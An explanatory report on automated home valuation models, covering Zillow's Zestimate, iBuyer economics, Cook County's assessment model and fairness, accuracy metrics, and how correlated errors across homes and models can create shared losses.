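# Automated home valuation, iBuying losses and the systemic risk of correlated algorithmic estimates

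## How homes are valued and who relies on automated estimates

An automated valuation model (AVM) is software that estimates a property's market value from data, without a person inspecting it. The best-known American AVM belongs to Zillow, a property-listings company that has worked on it since 2006. According to Zillow's *What is a Zestimate?*, the company publishes estimates, called Zestimates, for more than 110 million homes and refreshes them several times a week. Many people look up Zestimates out of curiosity, but lenders use automated estimates to decide how much to lend against a house, county officials use them to set tax bills, and some companies use them to make sellers cash offers within hours.

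Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020), in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, put the value of American residential property at more than $30 trillion and its share of the median household's net worth at about 70%. A wrong estimate for one house costs one buyer or seller some money. If thousands of estimates were wrong in the same direction in the same month, the people relying on them would lose money together, and some of them would be lending or buying with other people's money.

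### Why a home has no quoted price

A large company's stock has a price throughout the trading day because its shares are interchangeable and constantly traded. Houses have no such price because each one is different and rarely sells. Even two houses built from the same plans on the same street differ once one owner replaces the roof and the other doesn't. Redfin's *Only 28 Out of Every 1,000 U.S. Homes Changed Hands This Year* (2025) reports that turnover in the first nine months of 2025 was the lowest in at least 30 years. At that pace, the average home would sell about once every 27 years.

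*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026), a study of property taxes, defines market value as the price a property actually sells for, and counts only arm's-length sales, in which buyer and seller do not know each other. Under this definition, a home's value can be observed only on the day it sells and must be estimated the rest of the time. Even the sale price depends partly on luck. Zillow publishes a range beside each Zestimate because negotiation and shifting conditions can move the final price either way.

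### Three ways to estimate a value

All the usual methods fill the gap with comparable sales, meaning recent sales of similar homes nearby.

Before listing a house, a real estate agent values it informally. The agent picks a few comparable sales, looks at what competing sellers are asking, and suggests a price. This is called a comparative market analysis. Owners rarely pay for one, and the agent who prepares it usually hopes to win the listing.

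An appraisal is a more formal opinion of value from a licensed appraiser, who normally visits the house. The appraiser chooses a few comparable sales and adjusts each price for differences from the house being appraised. If one comparable sold for $400,000 and has a garage that this house lacks, the appraiser might subtract $20,000 for the garage, then adjust for floor area and for how long ago the sale took place. Once the adjusted prices are reasonably close together, the appraiser chooses a value within their range. Mortgage lenders want an appraisal because the house secures the loan, and if the borrower stops paying, the lender recovers only what the house sells for.

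An automated valuation model (AVM) uses many sales at once. Zillow's is a neural network, a model that learns patterns from past examples. It takes in hundreds of data points for each property from county and tax records and from multiple listing services, the databases where agents share their listings. It uses sales from an area as large as a county, so it can value a house on a street where nothing has sold for years. Each estimate costs almost nothing, but nobody walks through the house. Zillow tells users that its estimate, the Zestimate, is not an appraisal, and suggests that they visit the home, hire an appraiser or ask an agent for an analysis.

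An agent, an appraiser and a piece of software valuing the same house in the same week all start from much the same recorded sales. A second valuation by a different method is therefore useful, but not fully independent of the first.

### Who acts on automated estimates

The public is the largest audience for automated estimates. Zillow Group (2026) reported an average of 221 million unique users a month across its apps and sites in the last quarter of 2025. That total includes renters and casual browsers, so it is an upper limit on the number of people who consult Zestimates, and probably a high one. Sellers can compare a Zestimate with an agent's suggested list price, and buyers with the asking price.

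Mortgage lenders increasingly use AVMs, according to *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models*, a rule the FDIC wrote jointly with five other agencies. Lenders use them to decide whether to make a loan and to monitor the value of homes behind existing loans. The models they use are mostly not Zestimates, so Zillow's statement that most lenders will rely only on professional appraisals for loan decisions is fair as a description of its own estimates. The rule also covers decisions to renew, increase or cut off a home equity line of credit, which lets an owner borrow against the house as needed.

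Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders and turn them into securities, each have their own automated valuation model (AVM). These two models therefore affect loans made by lenders across the country, and the companies waive the appraisal altogether for some of those loans.

The agencies' rule took effect on 1 October 2025 (Mayer Brown, *Mortgage Originators and Secondary Market Participants Take Note*, 2025). It requires lenders and issuers of mortgage securities to keep controls that ensure confidence in the estimates, prevent data manipulation, avoid conflicts of interest, test random samples and comply with anti-discrimination law. Each institution designs its own controls. During the consultation, some commenters objected that lenders have no say in how AVMs are built and wanted the rule to bind developers and vendors instead.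 The agencies kept the duty on lenders, as the statute does. The five standards cover the quality of each institution's own estimates but not errors that many institutions' estimates share.

Tax assessors must value every house in a county, whether or not it is for sale, but just 16% of offices used AVMs in a 2019 survey by the assessors' professional association, cited by Smith and colleagues. (An assessment is an estimate of market value for tax purposes; an appraisal serves other purposes, such as a sale or a loan.) The rest used tables that price each extra bedroom or square foot, comparable sales chosen by hand, or other methods. The most common reason for not using AVMs was a belief that existing methods worked at least as well, which the research contradicts. About a quarter of respondents said that AVM results were hard to explain to taxpayers, and a fifth lacked the budget or expertise.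 The survey is seven years old and not representative, so today's figure may be quite different. Offices that use tables can also share mistakes, because many get their tables from the state or a private vendor.

There is good data on how many homes investors buy, but not on how often they use AVMs. The data company Cotality put investors' share of single-family purchases in 2025 at roughly 30%, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Investor Share Of Single-Family Home Sales Edges Upward* (2026). The listings site Realtor.com, in *Small Investors Dominate Purchases as Mega-Investors Continue to Retreat from the Market* (2026), put it at 11.3% of all purchases, or about 534,000 homes. The two firms evidently define "investor" differently. HousingWire reported Cotality's breakdown by size, in which owners of fewer than 100 properties made nearly a quarter of all purchases and larger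 owners made about 5%. A firm with a thousand houses in several cities has much more reason to let software do the first pricing than someone who can visit the second rental house they are buying. The 5% is therefore a better guide than the 30% to where investors might rely on AVMs.

### How an iBuyer earns money

iBuyers use an AVM to make quick cash offers on homes, then resell them, so their profits depend on the AVM more directly than other users' do. Opendoor began in 2014, and rivals including Offerpad, Redfin and Zillow followed. Buchak and colleagues found that iBuyers' share of sales in Phoenix rose from under 1% in 2015 to about 6% in 2018. In *iBuyers use data to buy houses and turn a profit*, the NPR reporters Vanek Smith and Ma noted that iBuyers accounted for only about 1% of recent purchases nationally when Zillow gave up the business in November 2021 after heavy losses.

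A seller who takes an iBuyer's offer accepts less money in order to sell quickly. In the markets where these companies operate, a listed house takes roughly 90 days on average to sell, and an owner with a new job in another city may not want to wait. Buchak and colleagues compared homes that iBuyers bought with homes that had the same recorded features and sold in the same zip code at the same time. The iBuyers paid 3.6% less, or about $9,000 on an average house, though part of that gap may reflect faults missing from the records. The companies also charged a service fee equal to or somewhat above the roughly 6% that a seller would pay in agents' commissions. They then made repairs, often little more than a coat of paint, listed the house and sold it for about 5% more than they had paid.

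In one example, an iBuyer pays $241,000 for a home worth $250,000, collects a fee of about $14,500, and resells the home for about $253,000. That leaves about $26,500 to cover repairs, the costs of the second sale, taxes and upkeep on the empty building, and interest on the loan used to buy it. While the house is empty, it earns no rent, and a leaking roof can go unnoticed for weeks. In a simulation of the market, Buchak and colleagues found that iBuyers would win nearly three times their market share if they could rent out each house without friction while it was for sale.

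If the AVM overvalues the same house by 5%, the company applies its usual discount to $262,500 and pays about $253,000, which is what the house will sell for. That leaves no resale margin, so the fee alone has to cover every cost. A drop in prices while the company owns the house does the same damage. iBuyers resold about half of their houses within three months and three-quarters within six.

Borrowing raises the stakes of pricing errors. At the end of June 2026 Opendoor held 5,459 homes with a book value of $1.85 billion, about twice the value of its holdings six months earlier. Opendoor's *Q2 2026 Open House* (2026) lists $1.76 billion of non-recourse asset-backed debt, whose lenders can claim the pledged assets but not the rest of the company's property. In the second quarter, interest was $29 million and the company lost $162 million. The loss is weak evidence about its pricing, because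 Opendoor made a gross profit of $86 million on the homes it sold and had operating expenses of $230 million, increased by share-based pay.

Opendoor bought 4,378 homes that quarter. Realtor.com's figures imply about 4.7 million home purchases in 2025, so at that pace Opendoor accounts for roughly four per thousand. Its share is larger in some places. Gregor Matvos, one of the economists behind the iBuyer study, told NPR that the companies concentrated on cities such as Phoenix, Atlanta and Las Vegas, which have many standardized houses in a narrow price range. There they bought none of the hardest-to-price 25% of homes. Companies that buy similar houses in the same cities will tend to be holding similar houses when prices there turn.

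### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Averaging several estimates tends to cancel independent errors, which are particular to each estimate, but it can't remove a common error that all the estimates share. Suppose ten friends lift a suitcase and guess its weight. Some guess high and some low, so the average will probably be quite close. If they then weigh it ten times on a bathroom scale that reads four pounds heavy, the readings will agree with each other, but their average will be four pounds too high.

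Home estimates contain both independent and shared errors. Vanek Smith and Ma gave noisy neighbors and an odd-smelling basement as examples of what the data leave out. Such omissions affect individual houses, so a company with 5,000 homes can expect to overvalue some and undervalue others. But if mortgage rates jump and buyers pull back, an AVM that depends on past sales will tend to overvalue every house in the city until new sales accumulate. Rival companies may make the same error even with different software, because their data overlap. Zillow takes feeds from multiple listing services, and Opendoor names its access to the same kind of listing data among its business risks. The extent to which the companies' errors coincide has to be measured, since each also has private data and its own way of weighing public data.

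Systemic risk is the risk that losses spread until a whole market or financial system stops working properly. One iBuyer's failure falls far short of that, however large the loss. A valuation error shared by many users would come closer if it reached the mortgages on ordinary homes, or if the companies that made it all had to sell at once and pushed down the prices of houses they had never owned. It therefore matters whether similar models produce similar errors across a market and, if they do, whether those errors affect anyone besides the firms that relied on the models.

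## How an automated valuation model works and how accurate it is

An automated valuation model (AVM) derives a pricing rule from homes that have sold and applies it to homes that haven't. Zillow keeps its model private, but Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, publishes the code for the AVM it uses to set property tax values, so outsiders can see how it works.

### Collecting and cleaning the sales

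An automated valuation model starts with a list of past sales and a description of each home. County and tax records supply the floor area, year of construction, tax assessments and earlier sale prices. Multiple listing services add asking prices, written descriptions and the number of days a home has been for sale. Zillow lets owners correct the facts about their own homes, since the records won't show an extra bathroom that nobody reported to the assessor. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) lists flood risk, airport noise and distance to transit among the data that Cook County adds about a home's surroundings.

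Some recorded sale prices don't reflect market value, such as when a mother sells to her son at half price. Smith and colleagues, who built experimental AVMs for most American counties, kept only arm's-length sales of single-family homes and dropped foreclosures. They also discarded any feature missing from more than half of a county's records, filled smaller gaps with statistical estimates, and pulled extreme values back toward the normal range, which reduces the effect of typing errors such as 20,000 square feet entered for 2,000.

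Zillow also excludes foreclosure sales, because they usually bring much lower prices than other sales. That makes sense for valuing an ordinary home in an ordinary year. But in a slump with many foreclosures, AVMs that exclude them would all miss the same sales, which would have some of the lowest prices in the market.

### Bringing old sales up to date

A sale price from two years ago needs adjusting for the change in prices since then to be a good guide to today's value. One way to adjust it is with a repeat-sales index, which uses pairs of sales of the same house. If a house sold for $200,000 in 2022 and $220,000 in 2024, its price rose 10% in two years. A regression combines thousands of such pairs into one price level for each year. Because each pair involves a single house, a shift toward sales of larger homes doesn't by itself push the index up.

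Renovation can distort estimates based on repeat sales of the same home. In the cheapest neighborhoods that Liu studied, 40 to 50% of the sale pairs were homes that someone had bought, fixed up and resold. Liu filtered these out by excluding pairs whose prices had changed implausibly fast.

A single index for a whole county can also be badly wrong. In Cook County's southern suburbs, prices in the cheapest fifth of neighborhoods rose 24% in 2021 and 19% in 2022, while prices in the most expensive fifth never rose by more than 10% in a year. If an AVM applied one average trend to both, its adjusted prices would be too low in the cheap neighborhoods and too high in the expensive ones. Alternatively, the model can include sale date and location as inputs and estimate their effects on price from the data.

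### Valuing one house

A hedonic model is a regression that explains a home's price by its measurable features, location and date of sale:

log(price) = base + features + location + date + error

The regression chooses the coefficients that minimize the total squared error across all the past sales. Because the model uses the logarithm of the price, each feature changes the price by a percentage, so a garage adds more dollars to an expensive house than to a cheap one. According to *Fair Property Tax* (Acevedo Villena, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Cook County's current AVM also predicts the logarithm of the price and then converts it back to dollars.

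Suppose the regression estimates a January 2025 price of $300,000 for a typical house with 1,500 square feet, one bathroom and a garage. The model is then used to estimate the July 2026 value of a house with 1,800 square feet, two bathrooms and no garage, in a somewhat more expensive neighborhood.

| Difference from the typical house | Added to log(price) | Estimate so far |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $300,000 |
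| 300 more square feet | +0.09 | $328,300 |
| Second bathroom | +0.06 | $348,600 |
| No garage | −0.05 | $331,600 |
| More expensive neighborhood | +0.08 | $359,200 |
| Eighteen months of rising prices | +0.03 | $370,100 |

The estimate is about $370,000. If the house then sells for $350,000, the estimate was 5.7% too high. The difference falls in the error term, which covers everything the equation leaves out, such as a sagging floor or a seller in a hurry.

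### Decision trees and neural networks

This equation gives a garage the same percentage value everywhere, unless the modeler adds terms to vary it. A garage is probably worth more on a street where parking is scarce. Gradient-boosted decision trees, which Cook County has used since 2021, pick up such combinations automatically. A tree sorts houses with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the floor area exceeds 1,600 square feet and whether there is a train station nearby, and gives every house in the same final group the same adjustment. The software then fits each new tree to the errors left by the previous trees. The sum of all the adjustments is the estimated log price.

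Because the adjustments come from past sales, these trees can't extend a trend beyond the newest sale in the data. If prices have been rising 1% a month and the data end in December, the estimate for March will reflect December's prices.

Zillow's neural network passes the data through layers of simple calculations with adjustable weights. Training gradually changes these weights to bring the estimates closer to past sale prices. Earlier Zestimates worked more like an appraiser. *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?* (Fu, Jin and Liu, 2023) describes a method that found similar homes recently on the market and averaged their prices. Newer methods make fuller use of the data, but they still reproduce patterns in past sales, so they work best when the coming months resemble the previous ones.

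### The range around the estimate

Qu, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging*, give the example of a property valued at 1 million. A lender would feel much safer with a likely range of 0.9 to 1.1 million than with one of 0.5 to 1.5 million.

One way to build a range around an estimate is to test many possible sale prices. For each price, the software calculates how large the model's error would be if the home sold for that amount, and rejects the price if the error would be unusually large compared with past errors. The remaining prices form the range. If nine in ten past sale prices fell within 15% of the model's estimate, the 90% range for a house estimated at $370,000 would run from roughly $315,000 to $425,000.

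Qu and colleagues tried setting price ranges from a model's past errors, using 414 sales in Taipei, and the ranges contained the actual price often enough to meet their target. But the method depends on new sales being like the old ones. If a company measures its errors in a calm year and prices then start to fall, its ranges will be too narrow across the whole market at once.

The price ranges Zillow gives with its estimates may once have been too narrow. Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, compared estimates before and after Zillow updated its model in June 2021. In the three months before the update, the average range was 22.7% wide, or about 11% on either side of the estimate, yet one sale in twenty differed from the estimate by more than 23%. In the three months after it, one in twenty differed by more than 16%, while the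 average range widened to 24.7%. Malik and Manzoor suggest that the earlier ranges understated the uncertainty. This is plausible, but Zillow describes the range only as the prices a home could reasonably sell for and doesn't give a probability, so it's hard to know how many sales should fall within it.

### What the accuracy figures measure

The median error rate is the percentage gap between estimate and sale price that half of all estimates fall within. Suppose an AVM values five houses with errors of 1%, 3%, 7%, 12% and 40%. The median error rate is 7%. Another common measure is the share of estimates within 10% of the sale price, which here is three out of five, or 60%. The mean error is 12.6% because the 40% error raises it. If the worst error were 80%, the median would still be 7%.

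The median error rate also leaves out the direction of the errors. An AVM that overvalues every house by 7% has the same median error rate as one that overvalues half of them by 7% and undervalues the other half by 7%. Only the second AVM's errors would cancel out for a company buying thousands of houses.

Tax assessors check for a common error across estimates by dividing each estimate by the sale price. Acevedo Villena and colleagues use the median of these ratios to measure the overall level, and the coefficient of dispersion to measure how widely the ratios are scattered around it. If every estimate is 7% too high, the median ratio is 1.07 and the scatter is zero, so the median ratio is better for detecting a common error. The error rates that Zillow and Redfin advertise combine the common error and the scatter in one number.

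### Why listed homes get better estimates

Zillow's published error rate is about four times as high for homes that are off the market as for those on it. Fu and colleagues recorded both rates in March 2022. Real Estate Witch's *Redfin vs. Zillow Estimate* gave both rates for Redfin and Zillow in June 2025, and *How Accurate Is a Zestimate?* (2026), by the Illinois real estate agent Dan Firks, gave Zillow's rates as of 8 August 2026.

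| Estimate and date | Listed homes | Unlisted homes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zestimate, March 2022 | 1.9% | 6.9% | Fu and colleagues |
| Zestimate, June 2025 | 1.94% | 7.06% | Real Estate Witch |
| Redfin Estimate, June 2025 | 1.93% | 7.38% | Real Estate Witch |
| Zestimate, August 2026 | 1.78% | 7.20% | Firks |

Redfin now reports a median error rate of 1.96% for listed homes. Each company measures its own accuracy on its own set of homes, so a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points doesn't show whose estimates are more accurate.

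The gap exists mainly because Zillow's model uses the asking price, along with the listing description, once a house goes on the market. The agent who suggested that price has usually walked through the house and noticed the new kitchen or the damp basement, so the price reflects information missing from the public records. Zillow then calculates the error by comparing the last Zestimate before the sale went pending with the final price, as Firks points out. Guessing that every home will sell for its asking price would also be quite accurate in a normal market, so much of the accuracy behind the 1.78% figure comes from sellers and their agents.

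For the $370,000 house, a 1.78% error is about $6,600 and a 7.2% error is about $26,600. The larger error matters more to most people who act on automated estimates. Homeowners who refinance and tax assessors who value a whole county deal mostly with unlisted homes, as do iBuyers, which often make offers before a house is listed. An iBuyer's resale margin of about 5% is smaller than Zillow's median error for unlisted homes. An iBuyer can improve on the Zestimate by inspecting houses and avoiding unusual ones, but its estimates have to be much more accurate to protect that margin.

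Kiplinger's *Zillow Moves to Improve Home Price Estimates* reported that the Zestimate's error fell from about 14% at its launch in 2006 to 4.5% by early 2019, when Zillow had just finished a contest in which almost 4,000 teams tried to improve the estimate. But the error rate for unlisted homes was slightly higher in August 2026 than in March 2022, even though Zillow has since moved to a newer neural network and added more historical data. Differences in which homes sold could explain some of this. The public records may also not contain enough information for much better estimates.

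A model with a low median error can still produce many bad estimates. Zillow's median error for listed homes in the Chicago area is 1.89%, and Firks reports that 96.1% of these estimates fall within 10% of the sale price. The sample has about 43,800 homes, so around 1,700 estimates were off by more than 10%, even though the model had an asking price for each home.

### Why only homes that sell count

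Zillow can check an estimate only when the home sells, and few homes sell in any one year. Nobody knows how accurate its estimates are for the rest.

Homes that sell probably differ from homes that don't. Owners often repaint and make repairs before they list. An owner who gets only low offers may decide to stay, and those offers never enter the data. This probably matters most when prices are falling, since many sellers then take their homes off the market instead of accepting less. Those homes will be missing from both the AVM's training data and the sales used to calculate its error rate.

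The mix of homes sold can also change a model's measured accuracy. Cook County revalued its southern suburbs in 2020 and again in 2023. Liu found that the 2023 values were one to two percentage points more accurate than the 2020 values within every price tier, but that the average error overall stayed at 26.7%. The cheapest homes had grown from 21% to 28% of sales, and the errors on those homes were twice the average.

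Companies also choose which estimates to publish. Zillow has data on more than 125 million homes but publishes no Zestimate for some of them, usually because the data are too thin or inconsistent. Fu and colleagues noted that Zillow also hid some Zestimates that conflicted with the asking price. Withholding a bad estimate is reasonable, but it leaves the homes that are hardest to value out of the error rate.

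### Whose homes get the worst estimates

Suppose an assessor's records contain only floor area. Two houses each have 1,500 square feet, but one is next to a highway and worth $200,000, while the other is next to a park and worth $300,000. A model using these records will value both at about $250,000, which is 25% too high for the first and 17% too low for the second. Smith and colleagues argue that poor data and simple models are now the most important reason why owners of cheap homes pay too much property tax and owners of expensive ones too little. Economists call this pattern regressivity, and it is a kind of common error because it pushes the estimates of many similar homes in the same direction.

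Smith and colleagues ran simulations to test whether more information improves estimates, using 26 million sales from 2018 to 2023 in 2,844 counties. They trained models on each county's earlier sales and used them to predict prices in the most recent year. Adding property features made the estimates more accurate in most cases, and regressivity fell in more than 99% of the cases where accuracy improved. They also estimate from simulations that adding public Census data about neighborhoods would make assessments significantly more accurate and fairer in hundreds of counties.

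The same problem affects consumer websites. Liu cites a 2025 paper in which Fu and co-authors found that Zestimates are least accurate in low-income neighborhoods, and that people there benefit from them most.

Until 2018 Cook County valued homes for property tax with a separate linear regression for each township, and staff then adjusted the results by hand without documenting the changes. The county revalues a third of its territory each year, so its new AVM reached Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023. Liu used 176,567 sales from 2018 to 2022 to measure how the ratio of assessed value to sale price differed between cheap and expensive homes, then compared the change in Chicago after 2021 with the change in suburbs still using older values.

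In Chicago the mean error fell from 40% to 28%, and about half of the regressivity disappeared. The assessed value of a $200,000 home fell by about 19% relative to a $543,000 home, which Liu estimates could save the owner of the cheaper home about $660 a year in tax. The statistical evidence isn't conclusive because there were only three regions to compare, and the p-value is 0.03 or 0.08 depending on the version of the analysis. The 28% error isn't directly comparable with Zillow's 7.2%, because it is a mean, which a few very bad estimates can inflate, and because each assessment has to apply to sales throughout the year.

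Before the change, assessments in Chicago's Black and Hispanic neighborhoods were high relative to sale prices, partly because homes there were cheaper. Among homes that sold for the same price, however, those in neighborhoods with more minority residents had lower assessments. The old model had pulled each home's value toward its neighborhood's average, which was lower in these areas. The new AVM used finer location data, and the gap among equally priced homes shrank, although the evidence for this is weaker than for the change in regressivity. Errors fell by 32% in the areas with the most minority residents and by 40% in those with the fewest.

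Another remedy changes the training goal. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a model can score well while overvaluing most cheap homes. Acevedo Villena and colleagues, who worked with the Cook County assessor, gave extra weight to errors on the cheapest and most expensive homes. They trained the model on sales from 2016 to 2024 and tested it on 26,641 sales from 2025. Each time the price doubled, the ratio of estimate to price fell by about 10% without the extra weight and about 6% with it. The extra weight increased the typical error on the log scale by only 1.7%. The county has added a related method to its software as an option.

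Trying to reduce that 6% to zero would be a mistake, because some of the pattern comes from luck in individual sales, as Liu explains. Even if a model values two houses correctly, one that happens to sell for an unusually high price looks expensive and undervalued, and one that happens to sell for an unusually low price looks cheap and overvalued. A model trained until the pattern vanished would end up undervaluing cheap homes and overvaluing expensive ones.

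### When prices leave their trend

In 2017, assessments in Cook County's southern suburbs were as regressive as those in Chicago, yet the new AVM brought no detectable improvement there in 2023. Liu attributes most of this to the housing market. Between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of neighborhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. Because assessed values stayed fixed between revaluations, cheap homes became less overvalued without any change to the model, which left less for the new AVM to correct.

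Price growth in the cheap neighborhoods then slowed to 4% in 2023, from 19% the year before. The AVM had valued each neighborhood at roughly the level its prices had reached, and the new values turned out too high where prices had been rising fastest. The effect was modest, a difference of about 4% between the fastest- and slowest-rising neighborhoods. In Chicago, where prices in the cheaper neighborhoods kept rising after the 2021 revaluation, the same kind of model undervalued the fastest-rising ones. Whether the model valued these neighborhoods too high or too low depended on what prices did after the county set its values.

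Liu compared two methods by building simplified models from the county's archived data for the southern suburbs, using the same features and sales for each. From 2019 to 2022, gradient-boosted trees, the more flexible method, did as well as a hedonic model or slightly better. In 2023 they did worse by 0.7 percentage points, perhaps because they had followed the recent trend more closely. Liu presents this as a proof of concept, since these weren't the county's actual models. The 2023 gap is small next to the 26.7% mean error in the real assessments, so the choice of algorithm seems to have mattered much less than the limits of the data. The average errors don't show whether the two methods were wrong about the same houses.

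### Which errors better data can remove

Some errors come from missing information that could be collected. Firks lists renovation quality, an awkward layout, a lot facing a six-lane road and unpermitted work. Better maps can identify the road. Photographs or an inspection could reveal much of the rest, but AVMs are meant to avoid that cost. Finer location data has already made estimates much more accurate in Chicago, where the old model was crude. In the northern suburbs, where assessments were already much more accurate, the new AVM reduced the mean error only from 17.1% to 15.9%.

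Even a perfect description of a house wouldn't predict its exact sale price, because one buyer may pay more for a garden they love and one seller may accept less to move quickly. The errors these differences cause are independent from house to house, so they matter less to anyone who owns or lends against many houses.

A turn in the market instead causes an error shared by many homes at once. Buyers and sellers usually agree on a price weeks before the sale closes and reaches the public records, so an AVM that relies on those records detects a fall in prices late. Newer signals, such as cuts in asking prices and homes that take longer to sell, can shorten the delay, but no data set contains next month's prices. More detail about individual homes, such as bathrooms and flood zones, could halve a company's median error rate and still leave it just as exposed to a sudden drop.

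## When many estimates share the same error

The danger from shared errors depends on their correlation, or how strongly they move together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). A company that has bought thousands of houses using its own software is at risk if its AVM's errors are correlated across homes, while a lender that orders a second estimate as a check gets less protection if the two AVMs' errors on the same home are correlated.

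### One model, many homes

Suppose an AVM's errors have a standard deviation of s, so that about two-thirds of them are smaller than s, and that the errors on any two homes correlate at c. A company adds up its errors on N homes. The variance of that total (the square of its standard deviation) includes s² for each home and c × s² for each pairing of one home with another. There are N × (N − 1) such pairings. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average error:

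variance of the average = s² × [N + N(N − 1)c] / N² = s² × [c + (1 − c)/N]

The square root of this is the spread of the average error:

spread = s × sqrt(c + (1 − c)/N)

The term (1 − c)/N shrinks toward zero as the company adds homes. The term c stays the same however many homes there are. With s at 7%, the average error has these spreads:

| Number of homes | Unrelated errors (c = 0) | c = 0.01 | c = 0.1 |
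|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| 100 | 0.70% | 0.99% | 2.31% |
| 10,000 | 0.07% | 0.70% | 2.21% |

Ten thousand homes at $300,000 each are worth $3 billion. If the errors are unrelated, the company's valuation of the whole portfolio will typically be off by about $2.1 million. If the errors have a correlation of 0.1, it will typically be off by about $66 million. Even that small correlation leaves a company with 10,000 homes no better diversified than one with ten homes whose errors are unrelated.

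The figures in the table are probably too low. If Zillow's errors for unlisted homes followed a bell curve, their median of 7.2% would mean a standard deviation of nearly 11%, which would make every figure about 50% larger.

Better data about individual homes would barely reduce the portfolio's error. With s at 7% and c at 0.1, each home's error combines a common part with a spread of 2.2% and a part particular to the home with a spread of 6.6%. If the company halved the part particular to each home, the overall error per home would fall from 7% to 4%. The company could advertise that improvement, but its portfolio would still be off by about 2.2%. The correlation would rise from 0.1 to 0.31 because the common part would be a larger share of a smaller error.

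The common error is also hard to measure in advance. Ten thousand sales in one month give ten thousand readings of the errors particular to each home, but only one reading of that month's common error. A company therefore needs data from many months, including some when prices were falling. Glennon, Kiefer and Mayock (2018), in *Measurement error in residential property valuation*, used popular house price indices to value individual homes in four large US counties. The average error was close to zero in 2005, but by 2010, after the housing crash, it was between 26% and 113%. An index is cruder than a modern AVM, and forced sales at low prices may explain part of the increase. Even so, a test of these valuations in 2005 alone would have shown almost no common error.

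The value of c also varies between pairs of homes. Liu found that Cook County's AVM erred in the same direction across the fastest-rising neighborhoods, which suggests that errors correlate more strongly between neighboring homes than across a county. An iBuyer that buys similar houses in a few suburbs should therefore expect a higher c than a lender with mortgages in fifty states.

### Several models, one home

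The same formula gives the error left after averaging several AVMs' estimates of one house, where N is the number of AVMs and c is the correlation between their errors. Averaging five AVMs with 7% errors leaves an error of 3.1% if their errors are uncorrelated and 6.4% if the correlation is 0.8. With a thousand AVMs and the same 0.8 correlation, the error would still be 6.3%.

Adding a second estimate can make a valuation less accurate. Suppose one AVM has 7% errors, another has 10% errors, and the two correlate at 0.8. Their simple average has an error of 8.1%, so the lender would do better to ignore the weaker model. In general, giving a weaker AVM some weight helps only if the correlation is lower than the ratio of the smaller error to the larger, which here is 0.7. Valuation companies have known about this for decades. *Method for combining house price forecasts*, a patent based on a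 1995 application, combines a repeat-sales model with a commercial neural network, and its formula for the combined error includes a term for how the two models' errors move together.

Combining estimates often helps in practice. In Glennon and colleagues' Florida data, combining several valuation methods cut the average error by more than two-thirds in some cases, and even a simple average could improve the estimates significantly. That could only happen if the methods didn't share all of their error. Qu and colleagues combined 63 valuation models for 414 Taipei homes. Weights estimated from the data worked better than equal weights because the larger models were more accurate.

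The correlation across homes and the correlation across models still don't settle how much a whole market is at risk. Suppose five AVMs each have 7% errors. Each AVM's errors correlate at 0.1 across homes, and the five correlate at 0.8 with each other on any one home. These numbers fit two quite different markets:

- All five AVMs miss the same fall in prices. Averaging them does nothing for a $3 billion portfolio, which is still off by about $66 million.
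- Each AVM has its own citywide bias, unrelated to the others'. The five agree closely on any one house only because they all miss the same things about it, such as the smell in the basement. Averaging them cuts the portfolio's error to about $30 million.

To distinguish these markets, a tester would have to correlate one AVM's error on one house with another AVM's error on a different house. The correlation is 0.1 if the AVMs all miss the same fall in prices and zero if their biases are unrelated. An easier way to do this is to calculate each AVM's average error for each county and month, and see whether the averages rise and fall together.

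### Why AVMs make similar errors

Most AVMs start from the same facts. According to MLS Now's *Realist Automated Value Model (AVM)*, the commercial model RealAVM uses repeat sales and listing data about the home and its comparable sales. If a county's file records a 1,500-square-foot house as 1,900 square feet, every AVM that uses the file will tend to overvalue it.

Different AVMs also use overlapping comparable sales. Suppose only three similar homes have sold nearby this year, and one buyer paid $30,000 too much after a bidding war. Every AVM that averages the three sales will be $10,000 too high. Models that use sales from a whole county are less sensitive to one odd price, but they all learn from the same county's sales.

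When a home is for sale, its asking price is another shared input. Clear Capital's *A Lender's Guide to the Top 3 AVM Testing Methods* notes that AVM providers can usually see the listing price or the pending sale price in the listing data. HouseCanary's *Why Prelist Benchmarks Matter More for AVM Accuracy* argues that many AVMs give the listing price so much weight that their accuracy on listed homes is inflated. HouseCanary sells a rival AVM and has an interest in that argument, but Zillow's and Redfin's near-identical error rates for listed homes are consistent with it. A lender that orders estimates from two such AVMs gets two numbers that mostly reflect the same asking price.

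AVMs also share the delay before new sale prices become available, and an appraisal is only a partial check on this.

A shared training objective is another source of common error. Cook County's assessor can choose an objective that reduces the overvaluing of cheap homes, but competing vendors have less reason to do so as long as their customers rank them by average accuracy.

The methods have also become somewhat more alike. According to *Uncertainty quantification in automated valuation models with spatially weighted conformal prediction* (2023), most AVMs are hedonic models, and developers increasingly build them from gradient-boosted trees or random forests. Some AVMs even have the same owner. ICE Mortgage Technology's *ValuEdge Cascade* offers lenders a sequence of six AVMs, all owned by the company. Each performs differently depending on the data available in an area, but a mistake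 in the company's property records could affect all six.

### What the measurements show

The best evidence from a mortgage company is old. Fleming and Kuo (2005), in *Method and apparatus for predicting and reporting a real estate value*, a patent belonging to Fannie Mae, compared four models:

- a hedonic model;
- a neural network using the same property data;
- a repeat-sales model, which updates a home's last sale price;
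- a model that converts tax assessments into market values.

Every pair of models had positively correlated errors in every county. The hedonic model and the neural network had the most strongly correlated errors, although their mathematics is very different. The repeat-sales model's errors were the least correlated with those of the other three. This suggests that a lender gets a more independent second opinion from different data than from a different algorithm. The correlations come from the sales used to build the models, so they may differ for new sales.

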